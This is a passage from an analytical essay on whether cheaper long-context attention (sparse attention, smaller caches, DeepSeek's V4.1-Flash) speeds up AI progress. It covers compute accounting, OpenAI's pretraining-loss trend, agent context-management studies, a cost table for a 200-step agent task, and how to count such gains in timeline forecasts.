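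### Byrnes's separate category for long context

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) puts innovations that enable long context in a separate category, which includes grouped-query attention, multi-head latent attention and YaRN, a method for extending a model trained mostly on short texts to longer ones. He considers this category very important but doesn't know how to quantify it. By contrast, he estimates that the core learning algorithm has improved less than tenfold since 2018, excluding the transformer and Chinchilla scaling.

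Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was worth about a factor of four per year. Byrnes takes this to imply a factor of at least 3,000 over seven years, and asks whether long-context innovations could contribute a factor of more than 100 to that total. He is skeptical but can't rule it out. Some individual savings are that large. V4.1-Flash's cache, for instance, is 276 times smaller than the dense example's at any length. But a smaller cache doesn't reduce training compute by the same factor, and most of a training run may use texts that the old design handled well enough.

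He also finds it odd that Gundlach and colleagues could explain the gain measured by Ho and colleagues while leaving out long-context innovations, which should have contributed something. Those innovations may have contributed very little to that measurement. At 4,096 tokens, attention takes 4 percent of the example model's compute, so even a replacement that used no compute would produce a gain of only 1.04 times.

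### A gain that depends on context length

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research organization Forethought, discusses what follows if most algorithmic improvements pay off more at larger scale. It uses an earlier version of the estimates by Gundlach and colleagues to measure progress from 2017 to 2025 in two ways. With training compute growing as it did historically, efficiency rose by a factor of 21,400, doubling about every seven months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, it rose by a factor of only 155, doubling every 13 months. Forethought suggests that mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning may also become more valuable with scale, though it considers the evidence on reinforcement learning inconclusive.

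The proportion of compute that sub-quadratic attention saves depends on the ratio of n to 12d, where n is the context length and d is the model width, and not on the total training compute. In the example model, cutting attention's arithmetic to a tenth reduces total compute by a factor of 1.04 at a context length of 4,096 tokens, 1.6 at 65,536 and 5.6 at about a million. These factors are the same whether the model trains on a billion tokens or 45 trillion.

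If the length stays fixed, a larger training budget can reduce the fraction of compute that cheaper attention saves, because developers usually spend part of the budget on a wider model. Doubling the width to 16,384 lowers attention's share of compute at 65,536 tokens from 40 to 25 percent. If depth also doubles, the model has eight times as many weights. Under Chinchilla scaling it also gets eight times as much data, so its weights take 64 times as much compute.

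Training compute and context length have risen together. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on contexts of 1,024 tokens in 2020, and V4.1-Flash was trained on contexts of a million tokens in 2026. Researchers who compare successive models without separating the two factors could easily attribute a gain from longer texts to the growth in compute.

A company's own measurements can have the same problem. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies usually ask how much compute last year's methods would need to match this year's model. In his hypothetical example, this gives a gain of about threefold, while testing the new methods with last year's compute gives 2.5-fold. He therefore expects the bias to be small if a company repeats the comparison every few months. For attention, the equivalent of the second test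 would use last year's text length. DeepSeek increased V4.1-Flash's text length 16-fold within a single run, from 64,000 to a million tokens, so the choice of length could change the result far more than the choice of test does in Davidson's example. For the example model, it would change the measured value of a tenfold saving from 1.6 to 5.6.

Even a careful comparison at short context lengths would miss the long-context benefit. Loss, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, is an average over all the tokens in a test set, and no token in a short text can depend on something 500,000 tokens back. Many common estimates of training compute also leave out attention. They multiply only the number of weights by the number of tokens, as Kaplan and colleagues did, so making attention cheaper doesn't change the estimate.

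DeepSeek's base models, before post-training, show that a model with lower loss can be worse at handling long contexts. V4.1-Flash had a lower loss than V4-Pro on all the company's private test sets, which include code and technical documents, although applying its weights in pretraining took less than half as much compute. But it scored 45.2 on LongBench v2, the test of questions about long documents, while V4-Pro scored 51.5. The comparison can't isolate the effect of attention, because the newer model also had better training data and several other changes.

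### The faster fall in pretraining loss in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then analyzed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on code that OpenAI had kept out of training. The loss, also called log-perplexity, fell by 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by 0.156 per year after that, about seven times faster. If the logarithm is natural, perplexity fell by 2 percent a year in the first period and 14 percent a year in the second.

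We can't tell which changes were responsible from one loss figure per model, and the type of attention in OpenAI's models isn't public. A rough calculation suggests that savings on attention alone were probably too small to explain a drop of 0.156 in loss. In the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, the part of the loss that training can still reduce was proportional to compute to the power −0.093. Using 1.2 times as much compute would therefore lower it by 1.7 percent. For a 1.7 percent reduction to equal 0.156, the reducible loss would have to be about 9, which means a perplexity of roughly 10,000, far too high for a modern model. Using 4.1 times as much compute would lower the reducible loss by 12 percent, which could matter, but OpenAI could have gained that much only if it had previously used dense attention on very long training texts.

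The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that requires no new kind of attention. OpenAI, gw argues, failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then, within a few months, applied the research and unused computing capacity it had accumulated. The change of pace coincides with a model that OpenAI's president described as the result of two years of research. It also fits the pattern that Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, in which pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and improved rapidly from GPT-5.3 onward. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

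Longer context could still have contributed through the way the models were tested. Code often uses functions defined in other files, and a model that can read those files predicts such code better. If OpenAI tested its newer models with more of the surrounding code in view, their loss would fall even if they were no better at short texts. The improvement would be concentrated in the later tokens, so it would show up in loss figures for each position in the text.

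Pretraining loss also doesn't depend on reinforcement learning (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*), the stage where long attempts make attention most expensive. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. They had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. If cheaper attention let a company run more or longer attempts for the same money, its pretraining loss wouldn't change.

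## Does cheaper long context speed up capability progress?

Cheaper long context probably speeds up progress somewhat, but less than you might expect from the savings on attention, because developers can get much of the same benefit in other ways. It could let a model reason for longer at the same price, let an agent keep its whole history in context, and let a model learn a subject from its prompt without being retrained.

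### Longer reasoning for the same money

*DeepSeek-V4* argues that quadratic attention fundamentally limits test-time scaling, which improves a model's answers by letting it write more reasoning first. With quadratic attention, doubling the length of a long chain of reasoning can nearly quadruple the compute it requires.

On the 60-layer dense model, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take about 4.7 seconds of H100 time, including 3.7 seconds to read the cache. If sparse attention cut the reading time to a tenth, the model could generate about 25,000 tokens in the same 4.7 seconds. In the time it takes to generate 100,000 tokens with dense attention, it could generate about 307,000. A tenfold cut in cache-reading time therefore lets the model use 2.5 to 3 times as many reasoning tokens in the same H100 time.

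*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports how much an increase of that size improves test scores. V4.1-Flash has an effort setting that runs from 1 to 100, and raising it from 25 to 100 takes about 2.5 times as many output tokens. This lifts the average on eight reasoning tests from 67.1 to 76.3 percent, and the score on DeepSWE, a set of software tasks, from 66.0 to 74.2. But settings of 60 to 80 achieve most of the top setting's accuracy with less than half its tokens, so a company that already runs its model at a high setting would gain little from raising it further.

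Without the saving from cheaper attention, 25,000 tokens of reasoning would cost about five times as much as 10,000. People would still pay that for a hard problem, but not for every routine request. So cheaper attention may do more to spread long reasoning to ordinary tasks than to raise the best score a model can reach.

The saving could matter more in reinforcement learning. *LexiHorizon* (2026) compares two 9-billion-parameter search agents, one trained with a limit of 128,000 tokens and the other with 64,000. Under the lower limit, many attempts ran out of space before reaching an answer, which weakened the learning signal. The agent came to use its tools less and gave far fewer valid answers. But with the higher limit, the agent did worse on all three benchmarks when it kept every tool result in full.

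### Agents that keep their full history

A coding agent's history fills up with files it has read, commands it has run and error messages. When the context window is full, the run ends unless something removes old material. Attention that needs less compute makes a larger window practical, but a developer can also have the agent summarize its history, delete old tool results or look things up in saved files.

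Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, compared larger windows with these substitutes by running the same four open models on SWE-bench Verified with four window sizes. In one version, the history grew until it overflowed the window. In another, a program deleted old tool results and then summarized older messages if necessary. The table gives the percentage of bugs fixed, averaged over the four models.

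| Window | Full history | Deletion and summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 10.0 | 45.7 |
| 64,000 | 34.3 | 49.3 |
| 96,000 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| 128,000 | 48.1 | 50.9 |

The larger windows helped a lot when the context was not managed, mainly because 79 percent of those runs had overflowed at 32,000 tokens. With context management, quadrupling the window added only five points. Fan and colleagues also gave the agents a tool for retrieving deleted results, but the stronger models almost never used it. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) similarly reports that managing the context helped when space was short and made no clear difference at 262,144 tokens, although the runs at different window sizes took place at different times.

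Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, reached a stronger conclusion with agents running on two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They made the agents summarize their work whenever the history approached a set limit of 8,000 to 48,000 tokens. Across six benchmarks, scores ranged from 3.7 points lower to 5.6 points higher than with the full history. Opus 4.5 solved 70.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified when it restarted from a summary after every action, compared with 70.0 percent when it kept the full history. On long documents, agents that searched the files with command-line tools nearly always matched or beat models that received the whole text.

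However, these tasks rarely test long memory. The median full history on SWE-bench Verified was only 32,000 tokens for Opus and 18,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On FRAMES, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, every summarizing setting lost between 1.3 and 3.7 points. Summaries also take tokens to write and leave less of the prompt in the cache. At list prices, they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's bill on SWE-bench Verified by 10 to 21 percent. The large savings that Belcak and colleagues report depend on providers charging less for models with short windows. Providers have a reason to do so, since an output token on three open models cost 3.6 to 7 times as much to generate with a window of 256,000 tokens as with 16,000.

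*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that compressing an agent's history can hurt its performance. Each time the number of dependent steps doubled, the odds of success fell by about 36 percent with an unaltered history and by half with a compressed one. Padding the history with extra text didn't speed up the decline. Summary quality may explain why this result differs from that of Belcak and colleagues, whose best summaries copied the task almost word for word and listed the plan and the conditions for finishing.

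If the number of steps causes the decline, a larger window can't fix it. An agent with a 99 percent chance of getting each step right completes 200 steps without an error only 13 percent of the time.

Splitting the work among several agents is another substitute for long context, since each agent needs only its own part of the history. In DeepSeek's preliminary tests, teams of V4.1-Flash agents nearly solved 30.0 percent of the programs in ProgramBench within eight hours, against 20.4 percent for single agents. The comparison doesn't control for compute, so the teams may have used far more tokens. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) instead has one agent work in separate branches. This agent's advantage over an ordinary agent with a million-token limit grew with the number of questions in a session.

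Rankings of different models are much weaker evidence. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), a test of building whole software projects, reports that only models with very long context windows reached the top tier. But V4-Flash, V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash all accept a million tokens, and their scores on the benchmark range from 54.2 to 65.4.

### Learning from material in the prompt

A model can also learn a new programming language or a company's procedures from documents in its prompt. This takes effect immediately, whereas retraining takes time and may harm its other abilities. With a large enough context window, an agent could keep months of its own notes and corrections in its prompt.

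This route has the least evidence. *DeepSeek-V4* mentions online learning, in which a model keeps learning while in use, only as something that efficient long context might make possible, and doesn't test it. LongBench v2 includes tasks that require learning from long material. However, agents that read selectively did about as well or better across the full benchmark than models that were given the full text, so searching the documents may often be enough.

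Dense attention slows down learning from material in a long context but doesn't rule it out. *VeriCache* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter dense model on an H100 takes about 5 milliseconds per output token with 5,000 tokens of context and 25 with 500,000. A 500-token answer would therefore take 12.5 seconds instead of 2.5. How well models learn from half a million tokens of material is a larger unknown, and probably depends on training.

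DeepSeek also points to training data. It credits essentially all of V4.1-Flash's gains from post-training to better tasks and environments, and reports no new algorithms at that stage. Attention that takes less compute made million-token attempts practical, but people still had to build useful tasks for the model to attempt.

### Context windows grew before sparse attention spread

GPT-3 accepted 2,048 tokens in 2020, Anthropic's Claude accepted 100,000 in May 2023, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached a million in February 2024. DeepSeek did not release its first large model with learned sparse attention until September 2025. The attention in closed models is mostly unknown, so some of the earlier growth may have depended on similar methods. But dense attention can also handle long contexts. The open model MiniMax-M2.7 uses it in every layer and accepts 200,000 tokens.

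Most requests are far shorter than these limits. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic on OpenRouter, found that the average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000 by late 2025, while the average answer grew from about 150 to 400. Programming accounted for most of the growth, with prompts that often exceeded 20,000 tokens. *DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average context of 32,700 tokens in coding traces collected with DeepSeek. A million-token window affects few requests today, though agents that run for days may change that.

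### What a 200-step task costs

Suppose an agent takes 200 steps. At each step it receives 2,000 tokens of tool output and writes 500, so its history grows to 500,000 tokens. The table gives the chip cost of running this agent on the 60-layer example model at $3.85 per H100-hour, the price Belcak and colleagues use. The sparse version does a tenth of the attention arithmetic and cache reading. In the last row, the agent replaces its history with a 2,000-token summary whenever it reaches 50,000 tokens. All figures assume that the chips run at full speed and that there are enough users to share each read of the weights.

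| | Dense attention | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, no prompt caching | $25.02 | $7.23 |
| Full history, prompt caching | $2.23 | $0.27 |
| Summaries, prompt caching | $0.36 | $0.09 |

Prompt caching matters most, cutting the dense agent's cost by a factor of 11 because the model processes 400,000 new prompt tokens instead of 50 million mostly old ones. Sparse attention alone cuts the cost by a factor of 3.5, since the model still applies its weights to the same old text at every step. Once caching has removed that work, sparse attention cuts the remaining cost by a further factor of eight.

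How much that is worth depends on what the developer would have done otherwise. If summaries would ruin the task, the alternative is a dense agent that keeps everything, and sparse attention saves $1.96 per task. But where summaries work, a developer with only dense attention could use them and pay 36 cents, so sparse attention would save at most 27 cents. The real saving would probably be smaller, because sparse attention saves less than tenfold on short texts.

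The table's figures also hold only if the cache stays in fast memory while the agent waits for its tools. By the end, the cache takes up 123 GB. Loading it from an SSD at 10 GB per second before every step would take 20 minutes in total, compared with four minutes of chip work for the sparse agent. With V4.1-Flash's much smaller cache, loading would take about four seconds.

Wu and colleagues encountered this bottleneck with coding agents. Their agents averaged 157 rounds and added only 429 tokens per round, so 98.7 percent of each prompt was already in the cache. By loading caches through idle network connections, they raised throughput by up to 1.87 times without changing the model.

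### Cheaper tokens and total demand

If the price of a token halves and people use three times as many, total spending rises by half. Cheaper attention could therefore increase AI's total compute use, and would affect progress partly through the extra reasoning and agent runs.

*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve them grows 3.4-fold. Epoch AI also calculated that the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could together produce 20 billion output tokens per second with Kimi K2.6 when prompts are 8,000 tokens long, but only 500 million when prompts are 128,000 tokens long.

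That is a 40-fold drop for prompts 16 times as long. If chip time per prompt token had stayed the same, the drop would have been about 16-fold, so attention and anything else that takes longer per token as prompts grow account for the remaining factor of about 2.5. Removing that factor would raise long-context capacity by less than the 2.9-fold gap that opens between demand and supply in a single year. The calculation assumes that chips process every prompt from scratch, so caching would help much more.

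Agents account for most of the token volume. eWeek's *AI Agents Use 5 Times More LLM Tokens Than Humans* reports that about 85 percent of usage involves cached input. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that agentic coding takes about a thousand times as many tokens as chatting about code, and that input drives the cost. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, had recently been doubling about every month. This growth is in work that benefits from cheap long context, but we can't tell from these figures how much of it low prices caused, because people also use agents more as the agents improve.

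### Entering the gain in a timeline model

Models that forecast AI progress typically use effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by a factor for software efficiency. Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, both have models of this kind, in which research raises the efficiency factor over time. Attention that needs less compute could enter such a model in several places, so it is easy to count its effect twice.

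Historical gains in training efficiency, estimated at 2.8 times per year, already come from inventions like sparse attention. A forecaster who multiplies that estimate by another 1.2 for attention needs a reason to think this gain comes on top of the usual ones. Even then the effect would be small. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year, so with the efficiency gains, effective compute grows about 14-fold a year. A one-time factor of 1.2 equals 25 days of that growth, and the upper limit of 4.1 for DeepSeek's training schedule equals a little over six months.

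Cheaper serving belongs in a separate term for the number of agents or reasoning tokens a company can afford. Here too, existing trends may already include these savings. Epoch AI reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while the chips' raw compute grew 2.6-fold, and better attention may have contributed to the difference. The falling price of a given level of performance also includes the savings, as do trends in benchmark scores if newer models used the savings to reason for longer.

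To avoid double counting, a forecaster can compare sparse attention with the best available alternative and count the difference once. In the 200-step example, that alternative is an agent that uses dense attention with caching and summaries, and sparse attention reduces the compute needed by at most a factor of four. If such agents use a third of a company's inference compute, switching them to sparse attention lets the company do up to about 1.3 times as much total work with the same chips. Research would speed up by less if experiments also limit its pace.

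The gain may also be temporary. Forethought argues that improvements that help more at larger scale become easier to discover as scale increases. Sparse attention helps more with longer texts, so if DeepSeek hadn't developed it, another company working with million-token contexts would probably have found something similar. In that case, the forecaster should count the gain only until the date when someone else would have made the same discovery.
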